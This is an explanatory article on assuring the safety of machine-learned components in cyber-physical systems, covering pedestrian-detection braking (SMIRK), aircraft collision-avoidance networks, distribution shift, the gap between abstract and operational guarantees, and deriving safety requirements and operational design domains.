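# Assuring the safety of learned components in cyber-physical systems: training data, models and guarantees

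## What a learned component is and why its safety is hard to show

A cyber-physical system is a machine, such as a car with driver assistance, an aircraft or an industrial robot, in which software senses the physical world and acts on it in a continuous loop. Programmers traditionally wrote this software by hand, but some parts are now produced by machine learning. To create one of these learned components, an algorithm adjusts the numerical parameters of a model, usually a neural network, until the model's outputs agree with a large collection of examples. The component's behaviour depends on those examples as much as on what engineers wrote.

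Safety engineers have decades of practice with hand-written software. Their methods depend on stating in advance what the software must do, then checking the code against that statement. Both steps are harder with learned components.

### From sensing to action, in a car and an aircraft

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the loop into four steps. Sensors monitor the surroundings. An analysis step interprets their readings, for instance by identifying the object ahead as a cyclist. A planning step selects an action, and an execution step carries it out through brakes, motors or control surfaces. The action changes the surroundings, which changes the next sensor readings. Learned components can do the analysis, the planning, or both.

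An error in a learned component can affect its later inputs, because the system's actions change what its sensors measure next. A program that mislabels one holiday photograph doesn't change the next one, but a car that brakes half a second late is closer to the pedestrian at the next camera frame. The car then has less time to react, and its camera may record a view that no developer ever collected.

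*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system in unusual detail. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for cars that detects pedestrians, and its code, data and safety argument are open to inspection. It runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. Radar tracks objects ahead, and ordinary code computes the time to collision from distance and closing speed. When that time drops below four seconds (about 78 metres for a car at 70 km/h and a pedestrian standing still), the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for a pedestrian. A second network flags images that do not resemble the training data. Hand-written rules then discard implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air, and if enough confidence remains, the car brakes at full force.

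SMIRK can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else, such as a traffic cone, which its developers call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but also more controllable, because the driver can still brake but cannot counteract an unnecessary emergency stop. A more sensitive detector will usually miss fewer pedestrians but brake unnecessarily more often, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to judge whether it is safe.

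The other example is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which tracks an aircraft and any intruders near it. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) explains that the system issues an advisory only when a collision threatens, to avoid distracting the pilot, and selects the advisory from a precomputed table of scores. The designers derived the scores from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each current state and action. A computer can use such a model to work out which action has the best expected outcome.

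*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) addresses the size of the table for turning manoeuvres in ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each of 120 million combinations of these quantities, the table holds five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Those 600 million numbers take up more than 2 GB, but the table had to be under 120 MB for existing avionics. A neural network reproduced the scores in 2.4 MB.

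Much of the research uses simplified open-source relatives of these networks, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. A version of VCAS in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) has nine possible advisories. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) call HCAS and VCAS proofs of concept and point out that a wrong advisory in the real system could steer the pilot towards the intruder. In a crewed aircraft, the pilot is part of the control loop and may or may not follow the advisory. The aircraft then moves, and the network receives a new state.

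SMIRK's detector is part of the analysis step and learned from pictures. The aircraft networks are part of the planning step and learned from a table that already contains an answer for every point on its grid. Learning from such a table is much easier to check.

### Training, testing and the i.i.d. assumption

Developers divide their examples into separate sets. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), defines training data as the examples from which the learning algorithm builds the model, validation data as those on which developers tune it, and test data as those on which they then evaluate the result. The sets are kept separate because a large network can nearly memorise its examples, so a score on the training data would partly measure memorisation. The word "validation" causes confusion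 because in software engineering, as Ashmore and colleagues note, it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs, while in machine learning it is a routine step that the development team performs during training.

SMIRK shows that splitting data for training and testing can take careful thought. Its developers generated images of eight simulated people, each in 616 scenarios of walking across or along a road, and put each person in only one data set instead of shuffling the frames. The development data contain three of the people, and an internal test set contains two more. The final verification data contain the other three, who are a child, a construction worker and a woman in business dress. If the frames had been shuffled, the detector would have been tested on images of the same person on the same road a tenth of a second after those in its training data.

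The usual justification for trusting a test score is that the examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. "Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same source with the same probabilities, so that night scenes, children and wet roads are as likely in one draw as in any other. "Independent" means that one draw carries no information about the next. Write D for that common distribution, f for the finished model, and y for the correct answer to an input x. The true error rate is then

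R = P(f(x) ≠ y), for (x, y) drawn from D,

and the test score is the fraction of mistakes among n test examples. If those examples are i.i.d. draws from D, and played no part in building f, the fraction equals R on average, and its typical deviation is √(R(1 − R)/n). For a true error rate of 7% and 1,000 images that is about 0.8 percentage points. A thousand video frames of only ten crossings carry far less information than the formula suggests, because neighbouring frames succeed or fail together.

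None of this applies on the road unless the inputs in operation also follow D. Agogino and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true distribution of inputs in use, so the test set serves as a surrogate for it. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the development data and that of the inputs in operation. Even a different time of day can cause one.

The effect can be very large. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) reports results for detectors that locate cars in three dimensions, using average precision, a combined score for finding objects and avoiding false alarms, with a maximum of 100. In the easiest cases, a detector trained on the KITTI driving dataset scored 87.2 on KITTI but 28.3 on the Waymo dataset. The drop was larger for a detector trained on Waymo, from 87.2 on Waymo to 9.8 on KITTI. The measure requires a close match between the predicted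 and true outlines, so some of the loss may reflect boxes of the wrong size rather than missed cars. Even so, someone who had seen only the two scores of 87.2 would have had no warning of these drops.

*Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) found the same weakness in leading pedestrian detectors, which did well on their own datasets but generalised poorly to others. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022) found failures even between two driving datasets with very similar camera positions, image resolution and geography. More recent detectors transfer better, but *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) shows that they still degrade at night and in glare.

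Production cars show a related pattern, though it is harder to interpret. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three cars at a test mannequin in the dark, varying the street lighting and the mannequin's clothes. The cars hit it in 59% of 167 trials. The Subaru hit it in 2% of its runs, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%. When the mannequin wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognise a walking person, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all. Kidd and Spivey could not tell whether the sensors or the detection algorithms were at fault, so the trials do not show that machine learning was the cause. Whatever the cause, they warn that a manufacturer may end up with a system tuned to the mannequin, because testing organisations use mannequins that meet a standard specification.

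A system can improve on a fixed test without being shown to be safe in conditions the test leaves out. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) found that night-time avoidance in its standard scenario had risen from 0% in 2019 to 60%. When the target wore the high-visibility clothing of road workers, night-time results varied by car, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

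### Where conventional software assurance breaks down

Engineers who assure hand-written software first list the hazards, decide what rate of failure they can tolerate for each, and turn those decisions into requirements on the parts of the system. Programmers write code for each requirement, and a reviewer can trace each piece of code back to its requirement and then to the hazard. Verification checks each level against the one above. SMIRK's time-to-collision calculation suits this scheme well because the requirement fits in a sentence, the code is little more than a division, and a reviewer can read it and test the edge case of zero closing speed.

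ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assigns each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D. The requirements derived from that hazard inherit its level, which determines how rigorous the software development must be. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how the standard applies to software produced by machine learning. Their analysis is now dated because standards bodies have since added documents such as ISO 21448 (2022) and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists. However, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) still cites it for the claim that conventional standards failed to address learned software.

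The standard presupposes a complete specification of what each component does. Salay and colleagues argue that a training set cannot replace this specification because it is always incomplete. They also consider a stronger claim, that perception may be impossible to specify even in principle. Nobody can write down necessary and sufficient conditions for looking like a pedestrian, and people seem to need examples to grasp such categories. If so, the task that calls for machine learning is the same one that lacks a complete specification. Engineers can still specify some properties, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and use them to filter out errors. They can also specify the data in detail and check the collected data against that specification. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*. They conclude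 that without a complete specification or adequate means to analyse the trained network, the safety concept usually has to move responsibility to other parts of the system.

This problem is less severe for the aircraft networks. Christensen and colleagues treat the score table as the specification, so a computer can compare the network with the table at every grid point. The comparison cannot show whether the table gives good advice, which depends on how well the Markov model describes real aircraft and pilots. Most systems have no such table. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), safety requirements are still scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unspoken expectations.

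Traceability fails as well. The program that runs a neural network is short and generic. The network's behaviour is in its weights, and no reviewer can find the ones that implement "recognise a child". Agogino and colleagues point out that the data encode the detailed requirements, and that for functions such as perception nobody can readily trace the general requirements down to the data as they would to code. Retraining adds to the problem because a slightly different training set can produce a network with a quite different internal structure, so parts of an earlier assessment may no longer apply.

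Salay and colleagues count 75 software techniques in the standard, of which 34 concern individual components. About 40% of those 34 have no meaning for a learned component, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Many of the others apply unchanged, mostly those that treat the component as a closed box, such as tests at the boundaries of the input range. In aviation, Christensen and colleagues report that developers have reconciled learned components with conventional assurance only for selected applications and only up to level C, the middle of five levels of criticality.

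The remaining difficulty is that a learned component makes errors even when everyone did their job, whereas a wrong output from hand-written code comes from a mistake that someone can find and correct. SMIRK's requirements allow its detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. A detector that fails on a certain coat in poor light will probably fail again on the next few frames, which arrive a tenth of a second apart. Five misses in a row are therefore likely to be more common than the one in about 600,000 sequences expected if misses were independent. For this reason, SMIRK has a separate requirement on runs of five images.

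Some errors also matter more than others. Julian and colleagues penalised their network more heavily for mistakes likely to change the advisory, and it still reproduced each of the table's turn advisories in only 90 to 94% of cases. Yet it outperformed the table on most measures in simulated encounters, partly because it smoothed over artefacts of the grid. A low average error that hides dangerous mistakes is more worrying. Dangerous situations are often rare, so they barely affect the average, and the training data may hardly contain them. *Challenges of Machine Learning Applied to Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* points out that for such inputs the output depends on the model's built-in tendencies rather than on evidence about the world.

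### The order of the work

Engineers respond by limiting the safety claim to an operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions under which the system or component is meant to work. SMIRK's ODD covers single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Engineers also gather a wider range of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Even for SMIRK's narrow domain, the method its developers followed requires 34 separate documents, datasets and other items.

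An assessor has to know from the start how a property of a model and a dataset can support a claim about a physical machine, because every later step relies on that link. The work begins with the safety requirement and the operating domain. The next steps are to collect data, record how they were produced, and test whether they represent and cover the domain. Test results can support a bound on the failure rate only after these steps. Mathematical proof can also establish properties of the network and the closed loop, and control engineering can limit what the component can do when it is wrong. Once the machine is in service, monitors check for signs that the assumptions no longer hold. The safety case combines all of this for someone else to judge.

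## How a guarantee about a model becomes a claim about a machine

Engineers can measure a detector's error rate on a set of images, or prove that a simulated car never touches a wall. To apply either result to a real car, they also need the premise that the images or the simulation's equations match the car and its surroundings in every respect that matters to the claim. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) write this step as a logical relation in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*

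### The relation between the two guarantees

An abstract guarantee is a property of a mathematical model and the data that go with it. Engineers can settle it at a desk, by proof or calculation, without touching a machine. An operational guarantee is a claim about the real system in its real environment, and observation could show it to be false. An assumption links the two:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

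The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". To see what the letters stand for, suppose a manufacturer puts a pedestrian detector like SMIRK's into a real car.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| m | The model that engineers analyse | A statistical model in which every image is an independent draw from a distribution D |
| x | Data and other material from development | The trained detector and its test images |
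| Ĝ | The abstract guarantee | On images from D, the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| w | The real system | The car, with its camera, radar, computer and brakes |
| e | The conditions during operation | A rural road in daylight and whoever is walking there |
| A | The assumption | The images that the car records on the road also follow D |
| G | The operational guarantee | On the road, the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |

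The assumption in the table is "no distribution shift", which Li and colleagues use as their example because it involves all four of m, x, w and e. They require every assumption to be satisfiable and falsifiable. Independent sampling from a single source would satisfy this one, and a statistical test on images from the road can falsify it by revealing a difference.

Suppose one encounter in ten happens in low sun, which none of the test images showed. If the detector misses 40% of pedestrians in low sun and 7% otherwise, its miss rate on the road is 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 40% = 10.3%. The operational guarantee is then false, even though the abstract guarantee still holds.

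If A fails, G is no longer guaranteed but may still be true, since the detector might happen to cope well with low sun. A must also include everything the conclusion depends on. In the example, G covers only detection, so the claim that the car stops in time needs further assumptions about the radar, the computing delay, the brakes and the road surface. Any of these assumptions could fail while the detector performs exactly as it did in testing.

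### Where the abstraction gap opens

The abstraction gap is the difference between the model and data behind a guarantee and the physical system the guarantee is meant to cover. Such differences can arise in several places, and good evidence about one is of little use in assessing the others.

The equations may misdescribe the physics. A car at speed v with constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 70 km/h, that is about 24 metres at 8 m/s², a plausible figure for hard braking on a dry road, and about 95 metres at 2 m/s², as on ice. SMIRK starts checking for a pedestrian at 78 metres, so on ice the car would hit a stationary pedestrian even if the detector never made a mistake. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give friction as an example of a quantity that engineers know only approximately and often model inaccurately.

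The model of a sensor can be wrong in the same way. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested this with a small autonomous racing car in a corridor with right-angled turns. A neural network steered the car using only LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. The researchers modelled the car's motion with equations that left out sideways slip, and calculated each beam's reading from the positions of the car and the walls. They then trained twelve networks that used 21 beams, and tried to prove that each would keep the car at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide. The proof succeeded for seven networks.

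All twelve networks then controlled the car in a real corridor with the same dimensions. This corridor had reflective surfaces, and when a beam bounces off one, the sensor reports no obstacle in that direction. Each network made ten runs with most of these surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. The car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs with the surfaces covered, but in only 76 of 120 with them uncovered. One network with a completed proof fell from nine safe runs out of ten to none, and another fell from nine to two.

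The other five networks with proofs each had nine safe runs in the unmodified corridor, but two without proofs had eight. The training algorithm was a better predictor of safe runs than a proof. All six networks trained with one algorithm had nine safe runs, whether or not the proof had succeeded, while the six trained with the other had between zero and eight. The numbers are small and come from one slow car in one corridor, but a proof clearly did not protect against a sensor fault that its equations left out. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) compares real scans from the corridor with the scan that the model predicts for the same position, and the reflected beams look like gaps in the walls.

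A dataset can misrepresent the world even if every image in it is accurate. The detectors whose scores fell sharply between the KITTI and Waymo datasets, for example, had learned from recordings of real roads. Simulated data carry an additional risk because a simulator includes only the conditions somebody put there. Khan and colleagues cite a warning that some of a system's functions may go untested when a simulation leaves out environmental conditions. The proportion of images showing each condition also matters. The manufacturer in the example above would have learned of the problem from a few images of low sun, but a test set with too few of them would still have given a miss rate below 10.3%.

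The written specification may differ from what people want. A requirement that covered only AAA's standard night-time scenario would allow a car that fails to detect anyone in a road worker's high-visibility clothing. The relation offers no protection here, because G is only the requirement as written. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* gives "maintain a safe distance" as an example of a phrase that has no precise meaning until engineers specify the context, the operating mode and the uncertainty.

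The network in the car may not be the one that engineers analysed. Developers often train and test a network with 32-bit numbers, then convert it to 8-bit integers so that it runs faster on a small computer. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, compared networks before and after such conversions. One 8-bit conversion of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changed its decision on 4.07% of 7,854 images but lowered its accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. The conversion corrected 102 errors, introduced 114, and in the other hundred or so cases replaced one wrong answer with another. None of 34 strict 32-bit conversions changed a decision.

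Rane also repeated the 8-bit conversion using a different sample of images to set its numerical ranges. The two converted networks disagreed on 3.44% of the images, so testing one does not fully test the other. The study is a single-author preprint that used everyday photographs and ordinary processors rather than a vehicle's hardware. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a far smaller effect in another image network, where 8-bit conversion changed 240 of 964,920 predicted labels.

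In both studies, where the conversion preserved accuracy, the changes fell mostly or entirely on inputs that the original network had decided by a narrow margin, so checking for them takes little testing. Rane picked the 200 images with the narrowest margins before any conversion, and testing on them detected every converted image classifier that changed at least 0.5% of its decisions. The simplest precaution is to test the converted network itself. Proofs need the same care, because a proof about a network's exact mathematics may not hold for the rounded arithmetic of the deployed version, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows.

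A machine's timing, like its arithmetic, can differ from what the analysis assumed. Ivanov and colleagues assumed a sensor reading every tenth of a second, during which a car at 70 km/h travels almost two metres. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the problems of running very large networks on a robot's own computer. Sensor streams arrive out of sync, programs compete for memory, and processors slow down when they get hot. Some controllers that refine a movement in many small steps make only one or two updates a second. An analysis that assumes a short, fixed delay doesn't describe such a robot, even if the network's outputs are identical.

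### From images to symbols, and back to action

A planner usually works with a description of the scene, such as "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead, crossing", and a proof about the planner assumes that description is correct. The collision-avoidance networks for aircraft likewise depend on a handful of numbers describing the encounter. If the tracker reports the wrong bearing, even a network that matches its table perfectly will give advice suited to a different encounter.

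*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* identifies three steps at which information can be lost: turning sensor readings into symbols, reaching a decision about those symbols, and turning that decision into physical control. The paper gives hypothetical failures at the boundaries with the physical world. A pedestrian may be missing from the scene graph, a data structure listing objects and the relations between them. An uncertain relation may enter the graph as a definite fact. A symbolic action may map to the wrong physical coordinates. These failures can all occur even when the reasoning about the symbols is flawless. SMIRK has a simple version of the problem with uncertain information, because its braking logic reduces a graded confidence to a decision to brake at full force or not at all.

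Foundation models make the step from image to symbol harder to check. These are large networks, trained on very broad data, that developers adapt to many tasks. A conventional detector chooses from a fixed list of classes, so developers can collect labelled images and count its mistakes in each class. A foundation model can also infer what objects are for, how people are interacting and what they intend, and it may combine camera images with language, maps and general knowledge to do so. Labelling "intends to cross" is much harder than labelling a pedestrian, because people may disagree about the right answer and the pedestrian may change their mind. The paper argues that the meaning of such combined representations is difficult to state formally. If so, engineers may struggle to write down the assumption that connects the symbols to the actual scene, let alone test it. Grover and colleagues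 list a related danger, in which the model outputs details that are not in the scene and the control loop acts on them.

Foundation models can widen the specification gap too. Developers may use one to turn a traffic regulation into a logical formula, and the result can be well formed yet omit an important exception. The proposed safeguard is to treat the model's output as a candidate for an independent tool to check. This works for a translated program or a proof, which a tool can verify, but less well for perception, because no tool can detect a missing pedestrian from the scene graph alone.

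For perception, the paper proposes that components pass on more than a label. A detector would also report the evidence for "pedestrian", the place and time to which the label applies, its uncertainty, and the conditions under which it is normally reliable. When those conditions do not hold, it would report "unknown". Engineers would also state which relations each conversion must preserve, such as relative positions, and verify that it preserves them. Others could then examine the assumption that the symbols match the street, but testing it would still partly require experiments. The paper is a research agenda and does not measure how often symbolic descriptions are wrong, or how much worse foundation models make them.

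### What published guarantees assume

Li and colleagues also examined which assumptions researchers state. They read 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Of these papers, 43 dealt with verification, 36 with control and 25 with runtime assurance, which checks or corrects a system while it operates. They looked for the word "assume" and phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to", and left out statements that nobody could refute, such as that the environment "behaves reasonably".

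They then labelled each of the 423 assumptions by hand with one or more of 14 tags, assigning 637 tags in total. Of these tags, 53.8% concerned modelling, 19.0% external constraints such as other road users or faults, 18.7% physical matters such as actuator limits and starting positions, and 8.5% sensing and perception. Most of the modelling tags concerned how the researchers simplified the system (35.5% of all tags) or whether the model is valid (14.3%). The remaining modelling tags, about 4% of the total, covered assumptions specific to neural networks, such as a limit on how sharply the output can change when the input changes slightly.

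Safety was the most common type of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety than for feasibility or performance, although one would expect safety guarantees to depend heavily on perception. The racing car's designers did write down a sensor model, but it left out reflections. When a proof includes no assumptions about the sensor, an engineer has even less idea of what to check.

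Some papers state the conditions for their guarantees in a form that an engineer can check on a real machine. Li and colleagues point to a controller by Yang and Ozay whose safety proof allows for missing sensor readings, as long as no more than a fixed number go missing in any window of a given length. An engineer can count the missing readings and see whether the condition holds.

The survey has several limits. Li and colleagues selected papers with explicit guarantees, so the sample probably contains too much modelling and verification and too little perception and field deployment. The team labelled the data by hand, which involves judgement, and labelled only a 10–20% sample twice to check consistency. They may also have put some assumptions about sensors or networks under the broad tag for simplifying the system. Page limits may have led researchers to omit conditions they had considered.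 The figures are evidence of what researchers publish, but they don't measure what engineers check in practice or how often each assumption fails.

A survey by Khan and colleagues of 186 studies from 2015 to 2026 found uncertainty about safety and specifications in 47.8% of them and environmental uncertainty in 28.5%. A paper could fall into several categories, so these shares should not be compared directly with the 8.5%. More than half of the papers on environmental uncertainty also dealt with uncertainty about safety or specifications. Researchers evidently know that an uncertain environment weakens a safety claim, but Li and colleagues found that few papers on sensing and perception had stated the exact conditions under which the claim still holds.

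### Is a proof worthless if nobody can verify its assumptions?

A sceptic can object that the implication supports no claim about the machine until someone establishes its premises. Agogino and colleagues concede that nobody knows the true distribution of inputs in use, so engineers can never confirm that there is no distribution shift. On this view, a proof that depends on that premise describes an imaginary car, and the word "verified" may persuade people to trust the real one more than they should. The network that had a completed proof and then crashed in all ten runs seems to support this objection.

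Engineers can use an assumption without confirming it, provided they state it precisely enough to know what would refute it and then look for that evidence. Ivanov and colleagues had written down what each laser beam should measure, so they could see that the failing scans violated their sensor model. Covering the reflective surfaces restored safe behaviour in about 90% of runs. When they removed five beams near the corner in simulation, they reproduced much the same pattern of crashes. They could not train a network that withstood the fault, but they knew where the proof had stopped applying, which they could not have learned from a record of crashes alone.

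The relation also allows a more useful question than whether an assumption is always true. Take one that concerns a single drive, such as "no beam is reflected during this drive". If the abstract guarantee holds, every drive that violates G must also violate A. It follows that

P(G fails) ≤ P(A fails).

If the assumption fails on at most one drive in 10,000, at most one drive in 10,000 can violate the guarantee, even if every failure of the assumption leads to a violation. Engineers still have to estimate how often the assumption fails, but they can do so from real drives, without waiting for crashes. They can also monitor the assumption in service and slow the car or hand over control when it fails.

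The reply has limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* notes that some properties depend on hidden physical states, future behaviour or information that is unavailable during operation, and that others take too long to compute. For example, the reflected beam gives the same reading as an open corridor, so a monitor would need a map or a second sensor to tell them apart. A test may also need many images to detect a distribution shift, and the car may meet a dangerous one before then.

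The reply also applies only to stated assumptions, and the survey suggests that assumptions about sensing and perception are often missing. The sceptic is right about a proof with vague or unstated assumptions, because no observation could show that the proof no longer applies. The objection is much weaker when each assumption comes with a test that could refute it, and engineers have run that test on the real machine in the conditions it will operate in.

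## Setting the safety requirement and the operating domain

Engineers have to derive the required accuracy of a pedestrian detector from the harm that missing a pedestrian would cause and how often the car encounters pedestrians, not from the detector itself. Both depend on where and when the car drives, so engineers have to set the safety requirement and the operating domain together.

### From a hazard to a figure for each image

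*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a safety requirement for an aircraft system. A camera on a taxiing aircraft sends images to a neural network that detects No Entry signs, and the system alerts the crew when they approach a restricted area. The pilots remain responsible for seeing the signs themselves, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure. Aviation guidance allows minor failures a probability of up to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

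The next step is to divide the tolerable probability among the components using a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that can lead to a hazard. Pai keeps the figures from an earlier assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues, under which the network and its supporting software may miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. However, he corrects their fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. An alert can also be missing when every device works but the network fails to recognise the sign.

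Aviation engineers normally assign failure probabilities only to hardware and rely on a rigorous development process for software. A trained network is also deterministic, in that the same image always produces the same answer. Pai still gives it a failure probability, because wrong answers occur as often as the images that produce them. This probability is the true error rate R, which has a value only for a given distribution of inputs, so the same network could meet its requirement at one airport and violate it at another.

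Pai then moves from signs to images. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s, the pilot needs three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at up to 6 m/s². Reaction and braking take up about 66 of the 85 metres from which the system must be able to detect a sign. That leaves roughly 1.2 seconds, in which the network processes 12 images. The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, so seven misses are enough to lose it. If every image has the same miss probability p, and the misses are independent, then

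P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 at p = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at p = 0.1, which gives about 0.5 in 10,000. The earlier assessment had used a cruder approximation and allowed the network to miss 19% of images, with five detections enough for confirmation. By Pai's formula, that combination would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

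These figures assume that the camera works, that nothing else at the airport resembles a No Entry sign, and that the images arrive uncorrupted and in order. They also cover only missed signs. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false alarms and wrong classifications makes the requirements too optimistic.

The independence assumption is false, as Pai acknowledges, because successive images show almost the same scene. He argues that the formula only sets the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic, correlated sequences. This argument works for the requirement on whole signs but not for the one on single images. A detector that misses all 12 images of one sign in ten, and no images of the others, misses 10% of images, as permitted, but loses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. Pai claims that the derived figures meet the safety objective "by construction", but this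 is true of the per-image figure only if misses are independent.

### Why per-frame accuracy does not settle the matter

The same problem arises for a car with an emergency braking system like SMIRK's. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A pedestrian is in the car's path once per 100 hours of driving, and the safety team tolerates one collision from missed detection in 10 million hours. If the car hits every pedestrian that the detector misses, the tolerable miss rate is

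10⁻⁷ collisions per hour ÷ 10⁻² encounters per hour = 10⁻⁵ per encounter.

The detector may therefore miss at most 1 encounter in 100,000. This limit depends on the estimate of how often pedestrians step into the car's path. In a town where they do so ten times as often, the same tolerable collision rate allows only 1 miss in 1,000,000 encounters.

The camera records 20 frames while there is still time to brake, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing all 20 would be 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Even if the car needed ten detections before braking, it would fail in fewer than one encounter in a million. A team that assumed independence would therefore conclude that 90% accuracy per frame leaves a comfortable margin.

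Now add a condition that hides the pedestrian in every frame, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge. If such a condition is present in a fraction c of encounters, and the detector misses a fraction p of frames in the others, then even with a single detection enough to trigger braking,

P(encounter missed) = c + (1 − c) · p²⁰.

If the condition occurs in 1 encounter in 1,000, the detector misses at least 1 encounter in 1,000, a hundred times the limit. Its overall miss rate per frame rises only from 10% to 10.09%, a change too small to notice in a test report, so the requirement has to apply to whole encounters rather than single frames. Improving the detector on ordinary frames barely helps, because p²⁰ was already negligible. The team has to make the detector work in the hidden condition, or exclude that condition from the domain, so that such failures affect fewer than 1 encounter in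 100,000.

The team can also relax the requirement on the detector by changing the system around it. Pai's sign detector has no backup, so its requirement is stricter than a redundant design would need. If a separate radar function caught 99% of the pedestrians that the camera missed, the camera could miss 1 encounter in 1,000. However, the radar would have to be that reliable in the encounters where the camera fails, and heavy rain might impair both.

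An average can also hide poor performance for one group of people. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a technical report, gives the hypothetical example of a detector for automatic trains that may miss at most 1 in 100 million people on the track. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 1 in 100 million, so the detector passes even though it misses people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate. Engineers can prevent this by applying the limit to each group separately, but only if the description of the domain distinguishes the groups.

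### The system's domain and the component's domain

The car industry uses "ODD" for the conditions in which the whole vehicle is meant to work. European aviation guidance calls those conditions the operational domain and uses "ODD" for the conditions in which the learned component is meant to work. The two domains can differ, so distinguishing them matters more than what they are called.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a learned component for take-off. Its domain covers altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above, and speeds up to Mach 0.4. Too few data exist for take-offs below sea level, so the designers restrict the network inside the component to altitudes at or above sea level. Something other than the network must then handle take-offs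 from airports below sea level. A network's domain can also be larger than the system's if engineers train the network on a wider range to make it more robust.

Engineers must also translate the system's operating conditions into the component's inputs. For a camera, they may describe bad weather through brightness, contrast and blur. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) makes this translation for VCAS, the simplified collision-avoidance system for climbs and descents. The system-level operating domain includes absolute altitude, but VCAS uses only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft.

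Kaakai and colleagues describe a domain by its parameters, their permitted ranges and, where relevant, how often each value occurs. The parameters cover the environment, the machine's operation and its health, such as whether the component must still work after a sensor fails. Ranges alone allow every combination of values, but the real domain often includes only some of them. For example, the take-off ranges include a speed of zero at 15,000 feet, but no airport has a runway that high. A usable description must also state how the parameters depend on each other.

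Kaakai and colleagues then sort data by their position relative to the domain. The examples below are for the network restricted to altitudes between 0 and 15,000 feet.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, away from its limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that belongs to the intended use | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
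| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination outside the intended use | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.5 at sea level |
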